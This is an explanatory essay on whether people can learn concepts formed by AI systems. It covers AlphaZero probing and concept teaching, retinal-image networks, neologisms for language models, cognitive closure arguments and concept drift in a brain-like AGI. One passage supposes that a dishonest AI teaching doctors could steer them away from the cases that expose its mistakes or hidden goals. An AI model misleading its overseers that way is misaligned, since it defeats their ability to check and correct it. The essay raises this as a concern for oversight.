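The Riemann proof seems to combine known concepts at great length. Repeated roots and theta lifts were both decades old, but using so many lifts in a row was a surprise. People have not yet explained the whole argument, so the code could still contain an important idea that nobody has noticed. The parts explained so far are familiar to specialists, though few know all of them. For now, the main obstacles to understanding the proof are its length and the division of labour among specialists.

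A Lean proof also cannot depend on tacit knowledge, because the code defines every object completely in terms of earlier ones. Readers can look up the definition of any unfamiliar object, but they can know a definition without having the concept. A number theorist could read the definition of a new object and have no idea what it is good for.

A better test is whether people can use the method on a new problem. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended it to a broader version of the hypothesis, assuming that three published theorems hold. This shows that the method is useful beyond the original problem, but it is weaker evidence that people have learned to use it, because Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems.

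The December definition could test whether people can make sense of a machine's concept, if the proofs hold up and Claude had a large part in finding the definition. Early signs suggest they can. Alpöge compares the experience to finally meeting the whole numbers. He is also certain that Peter Scholze and his collaborators had reached some of the results first. According to 鹭羽, he meant a proposed definition of objects called absolute shtukas. If people had already worked out part of the theory themselves, other specialists can probably learn it too.

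## What people can learn from superhuman game programs

Chess grandmasters have tried to learn concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It became stronger than the best conventional chess programs, which were already far stronger than any person. Any concept it shares with chess players therefore cannot have been copied from them, and any concepts of its own might be new even to a world champion.

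AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are worth considering. The search uses these estimates to examine many possible continuations. It usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network learns to predict the search's choices, which gives the next search better suggestions to start from.

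People and AlphaZero learn chess very differently. A child learning chess already knows about objects, goals and danger, whereas AlphaZero starts with random settings and is trained only on chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained it on about four billion positions, counting repeats. A person looking at one position per second, day and night, would need about 130 years to see that many. Each main layer of the network represents a position with 16,384 numbers at once, while a chess master keeps only a few chunks in mind. AlphaZero also stops learning when its training ends. Any concepts it shares with people therefore probably come more from the nature of chess than from a similar way of learning.

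### Looking for human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues searched the network for concepts that chess players already have, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Their tool was a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to work out a concept from the numbers in one layer of the network, called activations:

estimate = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The *z*'s are the activations for a position, the *w*'s are weights, and *b* is a constant. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probe on 30,000 others. They forced most of the weights to zero so the probe could not do much calculation of its own. A score of 1 means the probe is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

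Researchers also tried to work out each concept from the board itself and from an untrained network. Both methods worked poorly for many concepts, so the trained network must have calculated something that made those concepts easier to find.

Probes found many human concepts, including check, threats of checkmate and king safety. They could even estimate the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives a position. McGrath and colleagues report in their 2021 preprint that these estimates scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on.

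Many of the concepts appeared suddenly, after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, as human beginners do, and the importance of mobility and king safety later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, saw the same order when he compared games played between versions from different stages of training, before he knew the other results. The version from step 16,000 often misjudged the value of pieces and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions mainly improved at judging attacks on the king.

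AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by giving every first move about the same chance and gradually narrowed its choice.

Chance also affected what AlphaZero learned. In one common opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same design and rules. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two strongly favoured the alternative.

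The match with human concepts weakened in the later layers of well-trained networks. Probes for threats and for the balance of pieces did best in earlier layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Probes also did badly on many concepts about pawns, but this may be partly because most of the probes' weights were forced to zero, which could make pawns especially hard to detect because there are so many of them. When the researchers looked for patterns in the activations without starting from human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

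Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones.

### Why a probe does not show that the program uses a concept

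A network can contain information that it hardly uses. Stockfish's imbalance score adjusts the value of pieces based on the combinations they form. Probes could find this score in AlphaZero's early layers. But when McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions, imbalance contributed almost nothing.

A probe may also pick up something that only resembles the concept. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of them the estimate favoured White far too much, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look ahead a little by itself. The probe had apparently found AlphaZero's evaluation rather than Stockfish's, though the two usually agree.

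A better test would be to change the concept and see whether AlphaZero plays differently, but it is hard to change only one concept at a time. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an attacking rook, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check, which changes a second concept. An experimenter could alter the network's activations directly instead, but this might create a combination that never occurs in chess, and the network's response to it could be meaningless.

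### How to extract a concept that has no name

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for concepts in the network itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it, and they assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations.

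A position's activations are like coordinates on a map with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, written *v*·*z*, shows how far the position lies in that direction, much as a map reader can tell how far north a town is. The researchers found each direction as follows:

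1. They took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred in some position, and a worse one that the search had also examined.
2. They looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a value at every step, so that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the worse continuation.
3. Of all the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, which sets most weights to zero.

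(A list of zeros also meets the condition, so the calculation has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference.)

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Their values are (5, 2) and then (6, 3) along the preferred continuation, and (2, 2) and then (1, 4) along the worse one. The weights (1, 0) work because the first activation is higher on the preferred continuation at both steps. The weights (0, 1) fail because at the second step the second activation is 3 on the preferred continuation and 4 on the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

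Researchers looked for new ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas the program learns late in training are more likely to be new to people. Even so, many of the directions they found represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

To remove candidate concepts that were not useful, the researchers tested whether another network, the student, could learn them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. It trained on some of these positions and then tried to find the final version's moves in the others. Students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

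The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in the activations for human games, and again from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both.

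### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four top grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title of some kind, could learn these concepts. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

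| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved. Out of 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

One concept seems to involve provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to draw a black pawn forward, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, although players normally value the queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together. Without the advance,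 the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues say that the combination surprised the grandmaster, and admit that it is not obvious exactly what the puzzles have in common. The method provides examples of a concept without explaining it in words, so the grandmaster may have learned to recognize a pattern that nobody can yet describe, much as a chick sexer does.

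### How strong the evidence is

The results are encouraging but could be partly luck. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, at least eight of the ten would still be improvements about 5% of the time. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them to the first or last stage at random.

The experiment had no control group, so its results don't show whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might start to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the student networks did.

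The teachability filter also made the grandmasters more likely to succeed, because it removed any concept that an early version of AlphaZero could not learn quickly from examples. Some of the removed concepts might have been easy for a person, but others were probably hard for any learner. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether grandmasters could learn a typical AlphaZero concept.

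### What doctors learned from photographs of the eye

A second test comes from medicine, where networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. *Learning from small data* (2023) describes a network that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, could tell which was which 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). Ophthalmologists did no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Doctors don't need this skill, but it makes a good test because the right answers are known and the experts had no concept of the difference.

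It is hard to find out what the networks respond to. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports a network that identified sex correctly for about 85% of healthy eyes from a hospital whose photographs were not used in training, but for only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the fovea matters, but it doesn't show what a doctor should look for there.

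In a 2023 study, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues examined images that highlighted the regions a network relied on, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They tested these on new photographs, retested the nine that held up on another set, and confirmed five. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing before the lesson and did significantly better after it.

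Doctors can describe these cues to one another, unlike the chess concepts. But the network may also use cues that the researchers missed. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind such predictions as elusive. The doctors have learned a real difference between men's and women's eyes, but perhaps not the network's concept of it.

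### New words for machine concepts

People may find these programs' concepts hard to learn partly because they lack words for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for machine concepts. For instance, researchers who find something in a network that resembles the human idea of sentiment tend to call it "sentiment" and overlook the differences. A new word would remind them that it might be something else.

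Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words can describe any concept. They say that a description may be too long to be useful, just as it would be impractical to define "house" every time one is mentioned, and that a single word is easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". They also accept that people can have a word for something without understanding it, as when Putnam knew the word "elm" but could not recognize an elm.

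In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model new words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. For each concept, they added a word with no meaning to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on questions that ended by using the word to ask for a kind of answer. Each question was followed by an example of that kind, such as a single-sentence answer. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new word. On average, using the word moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

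The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, then used its description in the request instead of the word. This worked almost as well on average, at 83%, but not for every concept, so a model's account of its own concept needs testing. For example, one word that made the model use "like" more often had the full effect, but the model's description of it achieved only 32%, even though a person could explain the idea in a few words.

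When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack". "Give me a lack answer" makes no sense to a person, but it cut the model's answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request shortened the median answer of a larger Google model from 37 sentences to four. The two models apparently share an association that people don't have.

In these experiments, researchers mostly taught human concepts to a machine. They supplied the seven concepts and knew what each new word was supposed to mean. Nobody has yet shown that coining a word for an unfamiliar machine concept helps people learn it.

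### What share of machine concepts people can reach

No one knows what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters, but that is a poor measure of what people can learn, because the filters also removed familiar ideas and patterns that occur only once. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts they studied, but those concepts had already passed a test of how easy they were to teach.

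The current methods also miss any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations. The extraction method looks for only one concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several. If AlphaZero's most unusual concepts take these forms, the ones people have studied so far may be among those closest to human ideas.

The experiments therefore show only that experts can probably learn some machine concepts that are new to them. They do not show that people cannot learn the rest, since hardly anyone has tried to teach those concepts. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only a few examples of each concept, whereas Go professionals had years to study superhuman programs. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their plans fail. If a grandmaster still could not learn a concept after months of such practice,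 that would be better evidence of a human limit than getting two of four puzzles wrong.

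## Whether some concepts are beyond any human

One of AlphaZero's concepts would fail the unlimited-time test if no grandmaster could ever learn it, with any teacher and any amount of time. Nobody can run that test, so arguments about whether any concept fails it rest mostly on comparisons with animals and on the theory of computation. Some philosophers think evolution must have left gaps in what people can conceive. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, and thinks that people with enough time and memory could understand anything that any mind can understand.

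### Mysteries for rats and mysteries for people

Since the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky has distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) gives the example of a maze that follows the prime numbers, with correct turns at, say, the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions. He says rats cannot learn it because they lack the concept of a prime and no training can give it to them.

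The philosopher Colin McGinn gave such limits a name. As McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), defines it, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead to an understanding of it. The argument that human minds are closed to something goes roughly like this:

1. Every other species lacks some concepts that no amount of training could give it.
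2. These limits come from the way its brain develops, and the animal need not notice them.
3. Human brains are also products of evolution.
4. There are therefore concepts that no human can have.

Chomsky considers this conclusion a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that make people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects genes to both enable and limit the mind in the same way.

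A mind that cannot form a certain concept might still notice that something is missing. McGinn imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom. Chomsky (2020) adds that people may also be limited in the questions they can formulate, so there may be things they cannot even wonder about.

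### Whether the argument carries over to people

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth does not follow. People cannot see ultraviolet light, yet physicists have a detailed theory of it. Chomsky himself notes that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. A rat learns mostly from its own experience, while a student starts from what thousands of people have worked out and written down. Symbols may even help people form concepts they could not form before, as Carey argues happens when children learn to count.

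Anyone making this argument therefore also has to show that language, notation and culture leave some limits of the brain in place. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suspects that they do, arguing that these tools have greatly enlarged the abilities people started with but may not have added any new kind of ability. His view resembles Fodor's claim that learning cannot produce richer concepts than a person already has. Wolpert's view is hard to test because nobody has a list of the kinds of ability a mind could have.

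Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. No other species can fully understand physical reality. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has been true in all of *n* cases, the probability that it is true in the next one is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If some concepts are beyond each of a million other species, one can calculate a 99.9999% probability that some are also beyond every human. But the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans have no written language, because no other species has one.

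Comparisons with animals show that a brain can have limits its owner never notices. They give some reason to suspect that people have such limits too, but they don't identify the missing concepts.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn tried to identify a particular theory that people cannot reach, the theory of how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and argues that people have no way to form a concept of that property:

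1. People can examine their own consciousness by introspection, but this does not show them how it depends on the brain.
2. They can observe the brain, but the senses present things in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain an experience.
3. They can infer the existence of things they cannot observe, but only to explain what they do observe. They can explain the physical workings of the brain without mentioning consciousness, so these inferences will never lead them to the missing property.

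If McGinn is right, a larger brain would not help if it formed concepts the way ours does. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, Fodor describes this as the possibility that people are "smart in the wrong way".

The third step is the weakest. McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, so people already have another way of forming concepts. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might solve the problem, but would be very different from ours. He gives little reason why people could not use mathematical concepts to connect the brain with consciousness, as physicists use them to connect things nobody can picture.

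Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with feeling that one grasps it. Physicists can describe a particle that is in two places at once and predict what it will do, even if the idea never makes intuitive sense to them. Much of McGinn's evidence is that the link between brain and mind seems eerie or miraculous, which shows only that people don't feel they grasp it. This is a good reply to that evidence, but it does not answer his argument about how people form concepts. Vlerick and Boudry also acknowledge that they have not shown that human minds have no limits.

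The history of gravity supports their distinction. Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull another across empty space, and the philosopher John Locke concluded that a true science of matter was beyond human reach. Chomsky thinks Newton and Locke had a point, because later scientists accepted theories they could understand about a world they still found inconceivable. But Einstein later replaced Newton's pull at a distance with the curvature of spacetime, a concept that neither Newton nor Locke had. People's failure to conceive of an explanation in one century is therefore weak evidence that nobody will ever find one.

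### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people could not understand something for any other reason, he argues, part of the world would have an explanation that only superhumans could understand. He compares that idea to believing in the supernatural.

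His argument relies on the universality of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any program, given enough time and memory. The machine needs only simple operations, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving to the next one. A person with enough paper can do these too, so they can carry out every step of any program, including AlphaZero's.

To apply this result to minds, Deutsch also has to assume that thinking is computation. This would follow from the principle that a universal computer can simulate every physical process, which Nielsen calls the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle in *Interesting problems*. The principle is plausible but remains a conjecture. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. According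 to Conversations with Tyler, he believes that people can comprehend the universe but will never understand it fully.

Chomsky replies that an infinite supply of explanations could still leave some out, just as English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. The logic is valid, but English speakers can learn Greek. To support the claim that human understanding has a permanent limit, Chomsky would need an example of something people could not learn.

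### Following the steps without understanding them

The main objection to Deutsch is that a person can carry out a program without understanding it. Take the following instructions for the numbers 13 and 24:

1. Write the numbers side by side. On each new line, halve the first number, ignoring any remainder, and double the second. Stop when the first number is 1.
2. Cross out every line on which the first number is even.
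3. Add up the second numbers that are left.

The lines are 13 and 24, 6 and 48, 3 and 96, and 1 and 192. Crossing out the second line leaves 24 + 96 + 192 = 312, which is 13 × 24. A child could follow these instructions without knowing that they multiply the numbers, let alone why. They work because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, and the remaining numbers are one, four and eight times 24.

In the same way, someone who worked through AlphaZero's calculations by hand would find excellent moves without learning why they were good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980 about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

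Deutsch's best reply is that he never equated following a program with understanding it. He claims that people can create explanations, and that a machine's understanding would itself be a computation. A person who could run that computation as part of their own thinking, rather than just on paper, would understand what the machine does. One critic in the online discussion accepts that someone whose brain gradually gained extra hardware might come to understand anything, but adds that this person could no more explain it all to their former self than an adult could explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner.

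This reply is reasonable for people with enlarged brains but applies less to ordinary people. Written notes are a poor substitute for memory, and a list of chess chunks would not let a beginner recognize them on the board.

To extend his argument to ordinary people, Deutsch must also claim that there is only one kind of general ability to explain things, and that humans already have it. On this view, a chimpanzee cannot create explanations at all, so it is not just a weaker explainer than a person. Deutsch guesses that every AI in the full sense would also be a universal explainer, but he allows that other levels of ability are conceivable. His comparison with the supernatural is too strong, because a theory could describe ordinary natural processes and still be too complicated for a human brain.

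The disagreement depends partly on whether everything worth understanding has an explanation people can take in. A rule that predicts a drug's effect from a thousand interacting measurements might have no such explanation. Deutsch could answer that such a rule is not an explanation, and the biology behind it can be divided into parts people can understand. If Halford is right that people can relate only about four variables at once, those parts would have to be fairly simple. Science has often found such parts, but nobody has shown that they always exist.

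### Questions that people may be unable to ask

Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality requires something that humans cannot conceive of, even if it is as basic as a question, which a paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of. He is mainly concerned with questions that people cannot ask, so he sets aside those they can ask but never answer, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had.

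Wolpert's most specific reason for suspicion is the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite list of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols, such as the five in "1 + 1 = 2". Human language has the same form. Wolpert thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool people developed to talk to each other could express everything about the physical world. He imagines an ant that can describe the world only in scent trails and believes it has exactly the right tool.

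Mathematicians study infinitely long statements, but they write about them using finite ones. Wolpert says that these finite statements only point to the infinite objects, which remain outside what people can conceive. That is a very strict standard, since mathematicians can classify these objects and prove theorems about them. A limit to finite strings would also apply to an AI on a digital computer, which stores everything as finite strings of ones and zeros. The limit therefore could not explain why such an AI understood something that people did not.

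Other limits would apply to every mind. Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that some tasks are impossible for any physical device that observes or predicts, whatever the laws of physics. Even in a universe without chance or chaos, no such device could be guaranteed to always predict the future correctly.

Wolpert suggests that people could ask their more intelligent successors, biological or artificial, whether humans have been missing something. The answer would be hard to check. A successor might prove its ability by making better predictions, but it could do so through greater speed and memory alone, without any concept that people couldn't grasp.

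### Processes with too many steps to follow

Scientists already depend on processes that nobody can follow in full. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant steps, roughly those that matter for deciding whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans. A program that performs a billion steps in one second would take a person about 1,400 years to check, at ten seconds a step and 2,000 working hours a year.

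An opaque process need not contain any concept beyond human reach, since each step may be simple arithmetic. Humphreys considers it a "philosophical fantasy" to say that people could in principle do without the computer. He thinks philosophers should ask what real people can do in practice, rather than what a person with unlimited time could check, because a weather forecast that takes a million years is useless.

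A person might know every step of a process and still not understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of data, but a person would not know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in that data. Someone who already has the concept of temperature can ignore most of it. A new concept or a better mathematical method can therefore make a process less opaque, which fits San Pedro's view in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is a matter of degree.

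### Which limits matter in practice

The limits in this debate have different causes, and some are easier to overcome than others.

| Limit | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No physical device could do it | Always predicting the future correctly | Nothing |
| Human minds cannot form the concept | A theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right | A different kind of mind |
| Too many things to relate at once | A drug rule with a thousand interacting measurements | A simpler description, if there is one |
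| Too many steps | A weather simulation | A computer, or a concept that makes the steps unnecessary |
| Too much to learn | All 63 fields of mathematics | Specialists, better teaching or a longer life |

Nobody has produced an undisputed example of a concept that human minds cannot form. Finding one would be hard, because anyone who could describe the concept well enough to identify it might already have it. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that no such concepts exist.

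Limits of lifespan, speed and memory matter more in practice, since they would apply even if Deutsch is right. At the pace of mathematicians who started in the late 1970s, one person would need about 650 years to publish in all 63 fields of mathematics. Machines could give people far more to learn. Wolfram estimates in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that people typically use about 30,000 words, while a neural network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. Many of these may be useless outside the network. But if a million were worth knowing and a person could learn each in an hour, learning them all would take 500 working years.

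## Whether a brain-like AGI would drift away from human concepts

People could fail to keep up with a machine just because it formed more concepts than they had time to learn. A brain-like AGI might also drift, meaning that it would start with concepts much like a child's and, as it kept learning, gradually come to rely on ones that nobody could identify.

### The argument for drift

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

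1. A brain-like AGI would learn in much the same way as people do.
2. People who learn this way for many years end up with concepts that outsiders cannot follow.
3. The system would learn for longer than any person, or faster, or with more memory.
4. No community of human specialists could keep up with it.
5. Its world model would therefore fill with concepts that people do not recognize.

Byrnes holds a version of this view, and expects the world models of future AGIs to grow to terabytes and beyond. He says people can't understand some of an AGI's concepts without "years of study (or at all)", which groups together two very different kinds of concept, those people could learn through years of specialist study and those they couldn't learn even with unlimited time. He does not estimate how many there would be of each.

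He also considers whether people could supervise an AGI by grading its thoughts as they occur. He compares this to trying to judge how Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, is doing in a game by looking at a copy of the connections in his brain. The example shows that a raw record of a mind is hard to read, but not that the concepts in it are beyond people. The connections in a beginner's brain would be just as unreadable, and other grandmasters can follow many of Carlsen's ideas when he explains them.

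### A human way of learning without a human childhood

People all over the world have similar intuitions about physics and make similar mistakes. In a talk about his work, Byrnes attributes this to similar learning algorithms and similar experiences, such as picking up objects as children. A brain-like AGI would share only the algorithms, since it would probably not grow up with a human body in a human culture. Other researchers think that evolution built intuitive physics into the human genome. If they are right, an AGI would lack it unless its programmers put it in.

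The premise that the system would learn as people do is therefore only partly true, and its concepts might be unfamiliar from the start, without any drift. Learning from human material could keep them closer to ours. A system that learns from novels and home videos needs concepts such as "promise" and "birthday" to predict what people will do next, even if it never has a birthday itself.

### What more years of learning would add

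Later concepts don't necessarily replace earlier ones. Adults still hesitate over scientific statements that conflict with their childhood intuitions, decades after learning the science. If a brain-like AGI kept its early concepts in the same way, people could use them as common ground with it even after it had learned for the equivalent of many lifetimes.

A brain-like AGI might not keep human concepts. Artificial neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Designers would have to solve this problem for continual learning to work, but even then a system could keep a skill and replace the concept behind it.

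Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, a forty-year career would take less than five months. How much faster an AGI learned would also depend on how quickly it got feedback, so its concepts might become unfamiliar to humans much sooner in mathematics and programming, where it can check its own results, than in medicine.

The owners of a brain-like AGI could also copy it. Byrnes imagines duplicating an educated adult a thousand times and sending the copies to a thousand different jobs, where each would learn a different specialty. Unless they could merge what they had learned, the copies might eventually have as much trouble understanding each other as human specialists do.

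### Learning from the system

People might keep up if the system taught them. Grandmasters have already learned something from AlphaZero's puzzles, and a brain-like AGI could also explain itself in words, answer questions and adapt its lessons to each student.

But the number of concepts could be a problem even if every lesson worked. Suppose the system formed 100 useful concepts a day and a specialist needed a week to learn one. Keeping up would take 700 specialists, and after a year each would know 52 of the 36,500 concepts. At least one specialist would understand each concept, but a plan that drew on fifty concepts might need nearly fifty specialists to explain it.

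People would also need to check the lessons. Suppose the system teaches doctors a rule for prescribing a drug, and the rule matches the system's choices for 95% of patients. The doctors could do well on almost any exam without learning what the system does with the other 5%, which might include the cases where it is making a mistake or pursuing a different goal. A better test is whether the doctors can predict the system's choices in unusual cases. The system could help find such cases, though a dishonest one could steer people away from them.

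### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that the world favours some concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. They summarize information that is present in many places. In his example, readings from light meters outside a house and an office rise and fall together because both depend on whether it is daytime, so one reading helps to predict the other. A detail such as the shadow of a parked van affects only one meter.

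Someone who measured the light on different streets would arrive at the same concept, because it can be found in almost any set of readings. If many useful concepts are like this, a person and an AGI could form them separately and still understand each other.

Wentworth expects an AI to find concepts that people lack, but he thinks people will be able to grasp them. He compares them to the concept of snow, which someone from a desert tribe may lack but can easily form after seeing snow.

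Byrnes is not fully convinced that a brain-like AGI would keep to human concepts. It would also have to think about things that do not exist yet, including things it might build, and it may need concepts for these that people cannot read. Also, a concept can be natural only for a learner that can detect the relevant information. A machine that sensed every radio signal in a town might find regularities as widespread as daylight that no resident had noticed. The residents could probably learn about these with the right instruments, but some might be much more complicated than day and night.

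### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers have tried to measure whether different learners arrive at the same representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

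To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly.
2. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
3. They counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures, and divided by ten.

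If three of the ten neighbours match for a photograph of a beach, that photograph scores 0.3. The two models' alignment is the average score over all the pictures. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text resembled vision models more closely, although many of them had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that handled more tasks also resembled each other more. However, similarity scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. That is far above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it means strong agreement.

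They give three reasons to expect convergence. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also explain how text and pictures could lead to the same result. Some networks learn to treat two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance predicts:

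similarity = log [*P*(*a* and *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Suppose snow and sledges each appear in 1% of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. Counting photographs and counting stories would give the same number if both recorded the same events equally well. In practice they don't, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a picture cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech.

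Networks that learned which colour words occur together in text arranged the colours much as people perceive them, so what a network learns can be recognizable to people.

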